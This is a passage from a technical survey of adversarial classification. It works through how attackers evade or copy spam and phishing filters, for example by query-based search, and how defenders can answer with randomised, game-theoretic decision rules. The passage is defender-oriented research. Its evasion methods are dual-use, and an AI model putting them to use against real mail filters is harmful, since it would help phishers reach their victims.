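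The problem is still NP-complete in general. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses of three variables each. They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The total is m if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise, so finding an input with a positive total solves the 3-SAT problem. Still, they found the running times acceptable on the common models they tested.

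For a tree ensemble, this encoding is usually better than parities. A leaf ten tests deep needs one variable in the tree program but adds 1,024 terms to a parity expansion. A parity of ten features, however, is a single term in the expansion but needs a tree with 1,024 leaves. Binarised neural networks, whose neurons output one of two values, also have an exact encoding because each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

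### From the approximation to the original classifier

If the defender has dropped some parities, the program finds the cheapest evasion of the approximation, g, and the original classifier might still flag that email. This can happen even when g's average error is small, because the search tends to select emails whose score g underestimates.

Running the altered email through the original classifier shows whether it passes, but not whether it is the cheapest evasion, because g may flag a cheaper email that the original would let through.

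If f and g never differ by more than δ, the defender can bound the true cost from both sides. When the kept coefficients are exact, δ can be the sum of the absolute values of the dropped ones. Any email with g below −δ must pass the original classifier, so the cheapest such email gives an upper bound on the true cost. Any email that passes the original classifier must have g below δ, so the cheapest email that meets this weaker condition gives a lower bound.

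For example, let g be the toy score, the number of signs minus 1.5, and let the dropped term be 0.2χ₁₂₃. Both conditions then allow at most one sign and both programs give a cost of 3, so the true cost is 3. If the dropped term is instead 0.6χ₁₂₃, an email is guaranteed to pass only if it has no signs, at a cost of 6, while the weaker condition allows up to two signs, at a cost of 1. The true cost could then be anything from 1 to 6.

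The defender can close this gap by running the original classifier on the emails that meet the weaker condition, in order of increasing cost. After each failure, a linear constraint excludes that email and the solver finds the next one. Here, the emails that cost 1 and 2 fail, and the email with only the link, which costs 3, passes. Since every real evasion meets the weaker condition, the first email to pass is the cheapest evasion of the original classifier. If δ is large, though, the solver may have to find a very large number of emails before one passes.

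None of this is necessary when f is a ±1 decision and δ is below 1, because f and g then always have the same sign and therefore the same evasions. This is why the truncated toy sum gives the right minimum cost.

The bound can be tighter if the attacker can change only some of the features. The defender can compute f(x) exactly by running the original email through the classifier, so the only error is in the predicted change in f. By the bit-flip identity, only dropped parities that contain a switched feature contribute to this error, which is at most twice the sum of their absolute coefficients. Dropping parities made up entirely of features the attacker can't change therefore adds no error.

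If the basis comes from a regression on sample emails, the defender usually has no reliable value for δ, since the dropped coefficients are unknown. Each email that passes the original filter still gives an upper bound on the minimum cost. If the original filter flags every email the program proposes, evasions may still exist, because g may flag the emails that would pass the original.

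## What can an attacker learn without seeing the classifier?

The attacks computed so far require the score function, which attackers seldom know. But an attacker can often send a test message to their own account and see whether the filter blocks it. Each test, or query, reveals the message's label but not its score.

Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker can achieve with labels alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can ask for the label of any feature vector. The attacker tries to find a passing message whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. This doesn't require learning the whole rule.

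No method can find the attacker's best passing input with few queries for every rule. If a filter passes only two of the 2ⁿ inputs and the attacker knows the less desirable one, the attacker can only guess the other. Some rules are very easy to learn. If a filter flags a message exactly when certain features are all present, the attacker can take a flagged message and flip its features one at a time. The label changes if and only if the flipped feature belongs to the rule, so n queries reveal the whole rule.

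### Trading two changes for one

Linear scores lie between these extremes. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, even for someone who knows all the weights. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to almost exactly the threshold, and finding such a combination is known to be hard.

Their method gets around this by never asking which features matter. It assumes that every switch costs the same. It starts from the passing message, lists the changes that separate it from the message the attacker would prefer to send, and shortens the list in two ways:

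1. Undo one change, if the message still passes.
2. Undo two changes and make a new one, if the message still passes.

When neither step works, the remaining message has fewer than twice as many changes as the smallest possible evasion. Suppose instead that, apart from the changes the two messages share, the smallest evasion has m changes and the attacker's message has at least 2m. The m changes together lower the score enough for the message to pass, so the best of them provides at least 1/m of the reduction needed. The two weakest of the attacker's changes provide at most 1/m of that message's total reduction. Replacing those two with the best one therefore leaves a message that still passes, so the method could not have stopped.

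The search can stop before it finds the smallest set of changes. For example, suppose an email scores 2.8 above the threshold and has three weak signs of spam that each add 1 to the score and two strong signs that each add 1.5. Removing the three weak signs lowers the score by 3, so the email passes. The search can't improve on this by restoring one weak sign, which makes the reduction 2, or by restoring two and removing a strong one instead, which makes it 2.5. But removing only the two strong signs would also have lowered the score by 3.

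The guarantee also depends on equal costs. Suppose that in the toy detector, removing the link costs 3, the wording 1 and the sender 2. An attacker using the method can start from an email with no signs and restore whichever sign they try first. Restoring the link leaves a total cost of 3, but restoring the wording leaves a total cost of 5. This gap grows as the cost of removing the link rises.

### The 2005 spam experiment

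Lowd and Meek tried the method on two linear filters trained on their Hotmail data, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They set each threshold so that the filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail as spam. Each word the simulated attacker added or removed counted as one change, and the attacker was mostly limited to a fixed word list. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

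| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

In every successful run, the cost was at most 1.5 times the minimum. But in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a single change that affected the label, and the table omits these runs. Lowd and Meek attribute the failures to the restriction to words in the email body.

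At one test message a second, an attacker needs just under three hours to send 10,000 messages and three days to send 261,000. The slowest naive Bayes run needed almost 6.5 million, or about 75 days. These results are for word-based filters from 2005 that stayed the same throughout, with no limit on test messages. Lowd and Meek left open whether the method would work against a filter that is noisy or often retrained.

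### Evading takes less than copying

Linear scores on 1,000 features can produce more than 2⁴⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ different labelling rules. Each query gives one yes-or-no answer, so identifying the exact rule takes at least 499,500 queries in the worst case. The median attacks with 1,000 words used far fewer queries because they only had to find one good message.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, made this point for a broader family of filters. These filters have real-valued features, and either their flagged inputs or their passing inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the flagged region is convex, the attacker can test a limit on the total change to a message by making the whole change in one feature at a time, in both directions. With n features, this gives 2n messages.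 If the filter flags them all, it flags every message within the limit, so a binary search over limits finds close to the smallest change that evades the filter. This test doesn't work with Boolean features. In the toy detector, removing any one sign leaves the email flagged, and an attacker willing to make a larger change can't remove the same sign twice.

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studied the same search for Boolean features, but in order to tell a rejected loan applicant which few changes would have led to approval. The method applies to monotone rules, where adding a feature can only move the label in one direction, and it finds every nearest input with the other label.

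The number of queries depends on the rule's sensitivity, s, which is the largest number of features that can each change the label of the same input when switched alone. In the toy detector s is 2, however many irrelevant features are added. If the nearest evasion is k switches away, trying all nearby inputs takes roughly nᵏ queries, while this method takes about sᶜᵏ log n, where c is a constant.

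The saving comes from writing the rule as a decision tree and exploring only part of it. If switching one feature changes the label, the tree must test that feature on the input's path. If more switches are needed, the search moves to neighbouring paths one switch at a time. Blanc and colleagues proved that a monotone rule with low sensitivity always has a tree with short paths, and that no method can do much better in general.

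This answer is exact, while Lowd and Meek's is approximate, but the method is practical only for small changes. A majority rule on 1,001 features has a sensitivity of 501, and the median disguise in the naive Bayes experiment changed at least 23 words. The exponent makes searches of that size infeasible.

### Copying the rule from its outputs

An attacker may still want a copy of the rule, since the methods for computing an attack could then run on the copy. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) showed that the properties that make a filter easy to train also make it easy to copy.

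They call a class of rules efficiently learnable if some algorithm can use labelled examples from any distribution to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. They prove that if the defender's rule comes from such a class, an attacker who sees its labels on inputs from the same distribution can efficiently learn a copy that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of those inputs.

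The proof treats the filter's outputs as the correct labels. The filter belongs to the class and makes no errors on these labels, so the lowest error in the class is 0. The learning algorithm comes within ε of that.

Copying a classifier can be easier than training the original. The defender has to fit labels from people, which may not match any linear rule perfectly. Finding a linear rule that matches 51% of a sample can then be NP-hard even when another matches 99%, so linear rules don't strictly satisfy the theorem's condition. But the attacker's labels come from a linear rule, so a linear program can quickly find weights that match all of them. By a standard bound, about 63,000 random examples with thirty features are enough for a copy that is right on 99% of inputs, with 99% probability.

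Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on Enron email. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a support vector machine, used each to label further emails, and trained a new model of the same kind on those labels. The results broadly matched the theorem, and the support vector machine was easier to copy. Vorobeychik and Li say this is because it is the better learning algorithm, which helps the attacker as much as the defender. The attacker in this test knew the features and the type of model, so the results don't show how well an attacker without that knowledge would do.

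### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

The theorem limits the copy's error on the emails the attacker sampled from, but an evasion is usually an email that nobody has sent before. Suppose 95% of mail has at most one of the three toy signs and the rest has all three. The rule "flag only emails with all three signs" agrees with the toy detector on all of this mail. An attacker who learned that rule would drop the urgent wording, at a cost of 1, and expect the email to pass, but the detector would still flag it.

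An attacker who can query the filter discovers a mistake in the copy after one test, adds the result to the sample and retrains the copy. Someone who can only watch the filter's decisions on other people's mail can't correct the copy this way. Even with queries, the attacker may change a message more than necessary to get it past the filter.

The attacker needs a copy of the filter that agrees with it on every input that differs from a typical one in at most ρ features. This requirement matches Gourdeau's definition of robust learning if the filter is treated as the true rule. The number of random examples needed to learn such a copy can grow exponentially with ρ.

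*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proved this by comparing two rules. Each flags an input only when 2ρ particular features are all present, and the rules share no features. When ρ is 10, each rule flags about one random input in a million. A sample of 100,000 random inputs therefore has an 83% chance of containing none that either rule flags, in which case it can't be used to tell the rules apart. Yet for 59% of inputs, switching ten or fewer features is enough to satisfy the first rule, while the second almost always remains unsatisfied.

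Gourdeau later showed that the exponential growth remains even if the learner can also ask for the labels of inputs close to the random examples. This doesn't protect a filter from Lowd and Meek's attacker, who starts with a flagged message and can then learn any of these rules completely with n queries. The hard part is finding the first flagged input, and a phisher usually has one already.

Gourdeau also studied a more powerful query, which returns an input within a given distance of an example where the copy and the true rule disagree, or confirms that there is none. Robust learning becomes possible for many classes of rules, whatever the distribution, if that distance equals ρ, but with any smaller distance it is impossible in general, even for the simple rules above. An attacker can't get answers to such queries from a mail account, but a defender comparing a parity approximation with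 the original filter could compute them by integer programming if the filter has an exact encoding.

### When the rule has a few large coefficients

Queries are especially useful against a decision with a few large Fourier coefficients, because an attacker can find those coefficients using only labels. According to Gourdeau, Jackson proved in 1997 that an attacker with queries can learn any blocklist of the form "flag if (these features) or (those features)" in polynomial time when inputs are uniform. The method of Linial, Mansour and Nisan needs only random examples but takes quasipolynomial time.

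If the decision has low degree, the attacker can recover it exactly. In a ±1 decision of degree d, every coefficient is a whole-number multiple of 2¹⁻ᵈ (an exercise in O'Donnell). For degree 3, the coefficients are multiples of ¼, and at most 16 of them can be non-zero. An attacker who finds all the non-zero coefficients and estimates each with an error below ⅛ can round the estimates to the true values. The copy is then right on every input, so the smallest change that evades the copy is also the smallest that evades the filter.

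This approach can fail on high-degree rules. If the rule flags any email with at least one of thirty signs, a search would find only the constant term, and the attacker would conclude that no email passes, although an email with none of the signs does.

The search also needs labels for random feature vectors. To get them from a mail filter, an attacker must first turn each vector into an actual message, which is often impossible. Gourdeau cites a 1992 study in which Baum and Lang had a similar problem when they asked people to label handwritten characters generated by a learning algorithm. Many of the characters looked meaningless to the people labeling them.

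### Noise, query limits and random decisions

A single wrong answer from the filter can make Lowd and Meek's method accept a change that doesn't work. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, sending each query five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to just under 1%. Repetition doesn't help if the filter always gives the same wrong answer to the same message.

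Fourier estimates tolerate random errors better because they average over many different inputs. Reversing a random 10% of labels multiplies every coefficient by 0.8, so the toy detector's coefficients of ½ become 0.4. An attacker who knows the error rate can correct for this, but needs more queries.

A defender could also falsify some answers. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, 2026) studies learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. When inputs are uniform and low-degree polynomials approximate the rule well, an efficient algorithm reaches an error of η + ε, where η is the fraction of the data corrupted. This improves on the 2η achieved in 2024 and is the best possible. An attacker could therefore learn a copy that is right on nearly 90% of uniform inputs even if 10% of the answers were false. Falsifying answers would also hurt the defender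 badly, since each false answer on real mail either misses an attack or loses a legitimate message.

Limiting queries is less of a burden on the defender. An attacker with 1,000 test messages can't test each of 23,000 words even once, although knowing beforehand which words matter would partly make up for that. A limit per account also does little against an attacker with many accounts.

A filter can instead switch at random between two rules. Vorobeychik and Li show that if the rules disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs and the filter uses the first with probability p, the best copy among the defender's possible rules is wrong with probability Δ · min(p, 1 − p). For example, if the rules disagree on 10% of mail and the filter uses each half the time, the copy's error is 5%. Two accurate rules can't disagree often, so the defender can't make this error large while keeping both rules accurate.

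An attacker who knows the rules can still make this error. Suppose the toy detector chooses between thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 by a coin toss for each message. An attacker who sends the same one-sign email ten times will almost certainly see both outcomes and can work out that the threshold is random, but still can't know which threshold the next message will face. The email with only the link costs 3 and now passes half the time, so a phisher who gains 5 from each delivered message can expect only 2.5 from it. Removing all three signs always works but costs 6, so neither disguise is worth its cost.

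## How can a defender optimise decisions against an attacker who responds?

A defender can choose a separate probability of acting on each possible feature vector, where acting might mean blocking a message or passing it to an analyst. Tossing a coin between two thresholds is a special case of this. The defender looks for the probabilities that leave attackers worst off after they adapt.

*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* separates estimating what attackers would like to send from deciding what to do with each incoming message, two tasks that a classifier usually does at once. The estimate is learned from past mail, and the decision rule then takes into account that attackers will adapt and that resources are limited. For example, if analysts can read 200 emails a day and always read the 200 most suspicious, attackers have a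 fixed cut-off to stay below. Li and Vorobeychik criticise earlier work for ignoring resource limits and considering only deterministic rules.

### The linear program

The paper's approach leads to a linear program too large to solve directly. The version below is reconstructed from the abstract, so its details may differ from the published program.

Let q(x) be the probability that the defender acts on an email with feature vector x. An attacker who would ideally send x can send any x′ instead, which is worth v(x, x′) if it gets through and nothing if the defender acts. The attacker therefore expects v(x, x′)(1 − q(x′)) from sending x′, and u(x) stands for the most that this attacker can expect from any email. Let s(x) be the estimated share of attackers who would ideally send x, and t(x) the share of honest mail with feature vector x. The defender solves this program:

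- minimise Σ s(x)u(x)
- subject to u(x) ≥ v(x, x′)(1 − q(x′)) for every x and x′
- Σ t(x)q(x) ≤ c
- 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x

The first constraint expresses the attacker's best response without a "max". Each u(x) must be at least as large as the payoff from every possible email, and the objective pushes it down until it equals the largest of these payoffs. The second constraint is the budget, which lets the defender act on at most a fraction c of honest mail. The budget leaves out the time spent on attacks, which is reasonable if they are a small part of the traffic.

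With n features, the program has 2ⁿ⁺¹ variables, one q and one u for each vector. It has 4ⁿ payoff constraints, one budget constraint and 2ⁿ⁺¹ bounds on the values q(x). With thirty features, there are about 2.1 billion variables and about 10¹⁸ payoff constraints. If the defender takes the ideal emails from a sample of 1,000 malicious ones, there are still about a billion variables and a trillion payoff constraints.

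The program also assumes that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. If every delivered phishing email did the same harm, however much its sender had weakened it, the defender would need to know which email the attacker picks, not just its value to the attacker. A linear program can't represent that choice directly.

### An example with two features

Suppose the only two signs are a mismatched link and urgent wording, and every attacker would prefer to send an email with both. That email is worth 1 to the attacker if it gets through, and each sign removed halves its value, to ½ for one and ¼ for both. For simplicity, suppose also that honest mail is spread evenly over the four possible vectors.

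If the defender acts on every email with both signs, the attacker removes one and gets ½. But acting on only half of these emails works equally well. The original then gets through half the time and is worth ½ on average, and removing a sign brings no more than that. The defender has held the attacker to the same payoff with half the budget. In parity form, with χ₁ for the link and χ₂ for the wording, the rule is

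q = ⅛(1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂).

To hold the attacker to any payoff u, the defender must act on each email worth v with probability at least 1 − u/v. That gives the cheapest rule for each payoff:

| Attacker's best payoff | q with both signs | q with one sign | q with no signs | Honest mail acted on | Honest mail acted on without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
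| ¼ | ¾ | ½ | 0 | 43.75% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The defender can also get a better result while acting on the same share of honest mail. If that share is 25%, the best rule acts with probability 0.6 on mail with both signs, 0.2 on mail with one and 0 on mail with none. The attacker's best payoff is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 under the rule that always acts on mail with both signs.

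Randomising also lets the defender catch some attackers. If the defender always acts on emails with both signs, every attacker removes a sign and gets through. If the defender acts on only 49% of such emails, the original email is worth 0.51 to the attacker, so attackers send it unchanged and the defender catches 49% of attackers.

### Putting parities into the program

Li and Vorobeychik shrink the program by writing q as a weighted sum of a few parities. With 200 parities and 1,000 sample attacks, the variables are 200 weights and 1,000 values of u. The program stays linear because each parity's value on each email is a known number. In the budget constraint, each weight multiplies the average value of its parity over honest mail.

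A defender could choose the basis by solving the program on a sample of emails and then running greedy selection on the resulting probabilities, instead of using the paper's method.

A poor basis can cost more than the size of the missing weights suggests. The best rule with a 25% budget is

q = 0.25 − 0.15χ₁ − 0.15χ₂ + 0.05χ₁₂,

where the joint parity has by far the smallest weight. Without it, each sign adds a fixed amount to q. Within the budget, raising q to ½ for emails with both signs then means wasting ¼ on emails with one sign, and the attacker's payoff can't go below ½. The whole benefit of randomising at this budget has gone.

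### Adding constraints as the attacker finds them

Fewer variables don't mean fewer constraints, since each attacker can still choose among 2ⁿ emails. Li and Vorobeychik deal with this through constraint generation, which starts with a few constraints and adds others only when the current solution violates them. They had already combined the technique with a model of evasion in 2014, when Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, used it to train classifiers. For the decision rule, it would work like this:

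1. For each attacker, include only the constraint for the email that attacker would ideally send.
2. Solve the program to get q and the values of u.
3. Compute each attacker's best response to this q.
4. If a best response is worth more than the program's u for that attacker, add its constraint and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the two-feature example with a budget of 25%, this takes three rounds:

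| Round | q with both signs | q with link only | q with wording only | Payoff in the program | Attacker's best response | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | remove the wording | ½ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | remove the link | ½ |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | send the original | 0.4 |

In the first round, the program has no constraint for weakened emails, so it assigns the whole budget to the original. Each best response is then an email that the program had no constraint for. The email with no signs never needs a constraint, because it is worth only ¼.

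The procedure must end, because each round adds a missing email and there are finitely many emails. The defender can also stop early and know the most it could still gain. Leaving out constraints can only lower the program's value, so that value is a lower bound on the best achievable payoff. The real payoff under the current rule is an upper bound. After the second round, these bounds are ⅓ and ½.

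Far fewer than a trillion constraints are also needed to determine the optimal value. By a standard result, a linear program with 1,200 variables has a set of at most 1,200 constraints that gives the same optimal value as the full set. The procedure may add many others before it finds such a set.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. The payoff is the product of v and 1 − q, so it isn't linear. But if v depends only on the number of changes, the defender can use the integer program for evasion to find the lowest q for each possible number of changes. With thirty features and 1,000 attackers, that means 31,000 integer programs per round. Coordinate greedy can find most of the violated constraints faster, so the exact search is needed only when coordinate greedy finds none.

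The abstract describes the resulting rules as near-optimal and reports extensive experiments that support the method. The gap between these rules and the optimum must depend on the basis as well as the search, as the missing joint parity shows.

### Keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1

A weighted sum of parities can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. If the program enforces these limits only on a sample of emails, its solution can set q below 0 on the others. A negative probability on honest mail reduces the computed loss, which offsets losses elsewhere.

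The two-feature example shows the effect when the basis has only the constant and the two single features. Without the lower limit, the program sets q to 0.625 for both signs, 0.25 for one and −0.125 for none. It reports a payoff of 0.375, which is impossible because the best rule with all four parities lowers the payoff only to 0.4. Replacing the negative value with 0 gives a valid rule, but the defender would then act on 28% of honest mail, exceeding the budget of 25%.

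Constraint generation can also handle this. In each round, the defender solves two more integer programs to find the emails with the highest and lowest q, and adds a constraint for any value outside the limits.

A safeguard that takes less computation is to require that the absolute weights of the other parities add up to no more than the smaller of the constant and 1 minus the constant. Then q stays between 0 and 1 on every input. This condition is stricter than necessary: the best rule in the example never gives an invalid probability, yet it fails the condition because 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 is more than 0.25.

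### When does randomising help?

The benefit of randomising depends on how much an attacker loses by changing the email. If changes lose the attacker nothing, every email is worth 1. Unless a rule that never randomises acts on every email, attackers will send one it leaves untouched and get the full payoff of 1. Acting on a random quarter of all mail reduces that payoff to ¾. At the other extreme, if any change ruins the attack and the budget covers every email like the original, the defender should act on all of those emails.

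The random switch between two classifiers that Vorobeychik and Li analysed is a special case of q in which the defender can adjust only p, the probability of using the first classifier. Emails that both classifiers flag have q = 1, and emails that only the first flags have q = p.

Call the two error rates ε₁ and ε₂, with the second classifier at least as accurate as the first, and let Δ again be the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. In the simplest version, the defender puts a weight of β on the error in an attacker's copy of the filter and 1 − β on the filter's own error. The best p is ½ if

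βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

and 0 if the inequality is reversed. As p rises from 0 to ½, the copy's error and the filter's own error both grow in a straight line, so the best choice is at one end. With error rates of 6% and 4%, 10% disagreement and equal weights, the two sides are 0.05 and 0.01, and the defender should toss a fair coin. If β is only 0.1, they are 0.01 and 0.018, and the defender should always use the more accurate classifier.

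Vorobeychik and Li then modelled the attacks themselves. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input that evades one of the two classifiers. An input that evades the first always succeeds when the filter uses that classifier, which happens with probability p, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the filter uses the second. Its overall probability of success is therefore 1 − Δ + pΔ. For an input that evades the second classifier, the probability is 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks the option with the higher probability, so the defender does best at p = ½, where both equal 1 − Δ/2.

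The error rates limit how much this result can help, although they don't appear in it. Two classifiers with errors of 2% and 3% can disagree on at most 5% of inputs, so the attack succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often and so do worse. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that the model is too narrow, not as a reason to use bad classifiers. An attacker who finds an input that evades both classifiers will succeed every time, whatever p is.

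For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually not randomise. In the simplest model, attacking a classifier affects a fixed fraction of inputs, regardless of whether the classifier was right about them. If the attacker targets the classifier whose manipulation does the most damage, it is always best not to randomise (p = 0). If the attacker targets the classifier that best matches the filter's behaviour, randomising can help, but only by drawing the attacker towards a classifier that is considerably harder to manipulate. When the attacker can single out inputs that the filter classifies correctly, randomising is worthwhile in more cases.

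Vorobeychik and Li suggest that spam is closer to the indiscriminate case, while spear phishing, which is aimed at a particular person, is closer to the targeted one. They also tested randomisation on Enron email by training one classifier on each half of the features and switching evenly between them. This made the filter harder to copy when the classifiers had little training data. With more data, the classifiers became more alike and the advantage faded.

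The linear program gives less extreme answers, such as 0.6 and 0.2, because it can set a different probability for each email. The attackers it models also respond to the probabilities and don't have to pick one classifier to beat.

### Random thresholds

A rational attacker stays just below a fixed threshold, so a defender who already has a good score can randomise just the threshold. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný studied this in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014). In one of their examples, an attacker chooses how many passwords to try per second, while the defender chooses how many login attempts justify an inspection. A low threshold catches more attacks but also many users who have forgotten their passwords.

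Randomising the threshold helps here, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the threshold is fixed at 10 attempts per second, the attacker makes almost 10. If the defender instead draws it uniformly from between 0 and 20, an attacker who makes r attempts per second goes unnoticed with probability 1 − r/20. If a detected attack achieves nothing, the expected number of useful attempts per second is r(1 − r/20), which is at most 5. This is about half what the attacker achieved against the fixed threshold, although the average threshold is still 10. Whether randomising is worthwhile depends on how many forgetful users the low thresholds catch.

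Lisý and colleagues include that cost by using the classifier's ROC curve, which gives the rate of false alarms for each rate of detection. Their game isn't zero-sum, so the defender's losses can differ from the attacker's gains. They find that randomising over several thresholds forces the attacker into less efficient attacks and lowers the defender's expected loss, both when the defender commits first and when the two sides choose at the same time.

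The linear program's rules are also random thresholds, because acting with probability q(x) is the same as drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each message and acting if q(x) exceeds it. Lisý and colleagues randomise the threshold on an existing score, whereas the linear program computes the score.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) found that this score should depend on the attacker's benefit from the attack. The defender in its model has to randomise, and should choose only among rules that act when the benefit exceeds some threshold. In the two-feature example with a budget of 25%, the defender fits this pattern. With probability 0.4 it acts only on emails worth 1, with probability 0.2 it acts on all emails worth at least ½, and with probability 0.4 it acts on none.

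The 2016 analysis also found that the weight on each threshold is mainly proportional to the increase in the attacker's reward at that threshold. This follows if a caught attacker loses a fixed amount L instead of the value of the attack. An email worth v, caught with probability q, then has an expected payoff of v − Lq. To hold that payoff to u, the defender needs q = (v − u)/L, so each increase in v requires a proportional increase in q.

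*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017) models a game in which the defender draws a classifier from one probability distribution and the attacker draws a way of manipulating the data from another. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malware, this approach gave a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than the best existing secure classifiers, even against attacks that the design hadn't anticipated. Unlike the theory of two classifiers, these results are evidence that randomising can help against spam as well as targeted attacks. However, the method differs from the parity program, and the results don't test that program's assumptions.

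### A way around the exponential program

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Loiseau and Roussillon (2021) place no restriction on the defender's rule and assume that the defender knows only the attacker's possible objectives and how likely each one is. They prove that a small number of parameters is still enough to describe the best rules.

The linear program for q simplifies in a similar way. Suppose the defender has settled on a value of u(x) for each attacker. The payoff constraints then say only that

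q(x′) ≥ 1 − u(x)/v(x, x′) for every attacker x.

The best q(x′) is the largest of these limits, or 0 if they are all negative, because any higher value would waste budget. For the two-feature example with u = 0.4, the formula gives 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6 for an email with both signs and 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 for an email with one. The limit for an email with no signs is negative, so its probability is 0.

With 1,000 attackers, the defender has 1,000 unknowns instead of a billion, and can estimate the budget from a sample of honest mail. To decide on a new email, the filter evaluates the formula for each attacker, which takes 1,000 short calculations. The defender doesn't have to choose parities or search for best responses, and the probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

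This weakens the case for the parity form in the simplest version of the problem. The formula works because lowering q(x′) makes no constraint harder to satisfy except those on the attackers' payoffs. It fails if, for example, the defender must act equally often on honest mail from two groups of customers, since lowering q for one group could then violate that requirement. The parity form can handle any linear requirement of this kind. It also suits a defender who wants the decision rule to be a short formula in the features.

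Loiseau and Roussillon also consider a defender who has to learn the rule while the filter is running and gets feedback after each decision. Their learning method has low regret, meaning its total loss is not much greater than that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

### Attackers who try again

All these rules treat each message as a single attempt, which is a serious weakness when attackers can resend. If the filter acts on an email half the time, the probability that at least one of five copies gets through is about 97%.

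This matters little for bulk spam, because the sender profits from each delivered copy and every copy has the same chance of getting through. But an attacker who wants to plant malware in a company may need only one delivery. Against the rule with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, that attacker can keep sending the original until it passes and get the full payoff of 1.

The filter can prevent simple repetition by computing its random choice from the feature vector and a secret key, so that identical vectors always get the same treatment. The attacker can still try different vectors. In the two-feature example, this attacker would send the original first, then the two emails with one sign, and finally the email with none. The expected payoff is

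0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.96 × ½ + 0.6 × 0.04 × ¼ ≈ 0.69.

The rule that always acts on emails with both signs uses the same budget and limits the attacker to 0.5 however many messages they send. Randomising is therefore worse here if the attacker can retry without penalty. It can still be better if a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, for example because the defender closes the account or warns the intended victim.

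### Misjudged attackers

The program also needs the attackers' preferences, which the defender has to estimate, but moderate errors do limited damage. If the defender underestimates the value of every altered email by a factor of at most r, the attacker's real payoff is at most r times the payoff the program calculates. In the two-feature example, suppose each change leaves 60% of the value, not the half the defender assumed. The rule designed for a payoff of 0.4 then allows a payoff of 0.48.

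Larger errors can make the rule useless. If changes don't actually reduce the attacker's payoff, the email with no signs is worth 1 to the attacker, and this rule never acts on it. A defender who knew this would have acted on a random quarter of all mail, limiting the attacker's payoff to 0.75.

Past attacks are an imperfect guide to attackers' preferences. Phishers who wrote their emails to get past an earlier filter may have removed the features they most wanted to keep, and a model trained on those emails would treat the weakened versions as the ones they prefer. The defender would then protect against attackers who prefer weak emails, and would overestimate how much an attacker would lose by switching to a stronger one.

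*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) argues more generally that games in which both sides know each other's aims are unrealistic in security. It uses adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's decision problem but treats the attacker's values and beliefs as uncertain. The defender simulates that problem many times to estimate the probability of each possible attack, then chooses the response with the best expected result. An earlier version of the approach worked only with two labels and with generative classifiers, which model how each kind of email arises. The 2020 framework removes both restrictions.

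The linear program can represent some of this uncertainty by including the same ideal email several times with different values of v, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the defender in the two-feature example doesn't know whether every change halves the value or no change reduces it, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. With a budget of 25%, acting on a random quarter of all mail allows the attacker a payoff of 0.75 in both cases. The rule with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 allows 0.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, an average of 0.7. A defender who minimises the average would prefer the second rule, although it gives no protection if changes don't reduce the value.

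## How can the classifier itself be made harder to evade?

A defender can also train the classifier so that its weights still separate malicious from legitimate mail after attackers change their messages. The most direct way is to include the attackers' responses as constraints in the training problem. Other methods retrain the classifier on computed evasions or adjust a network's weights after training.

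### Swapping one feature for another

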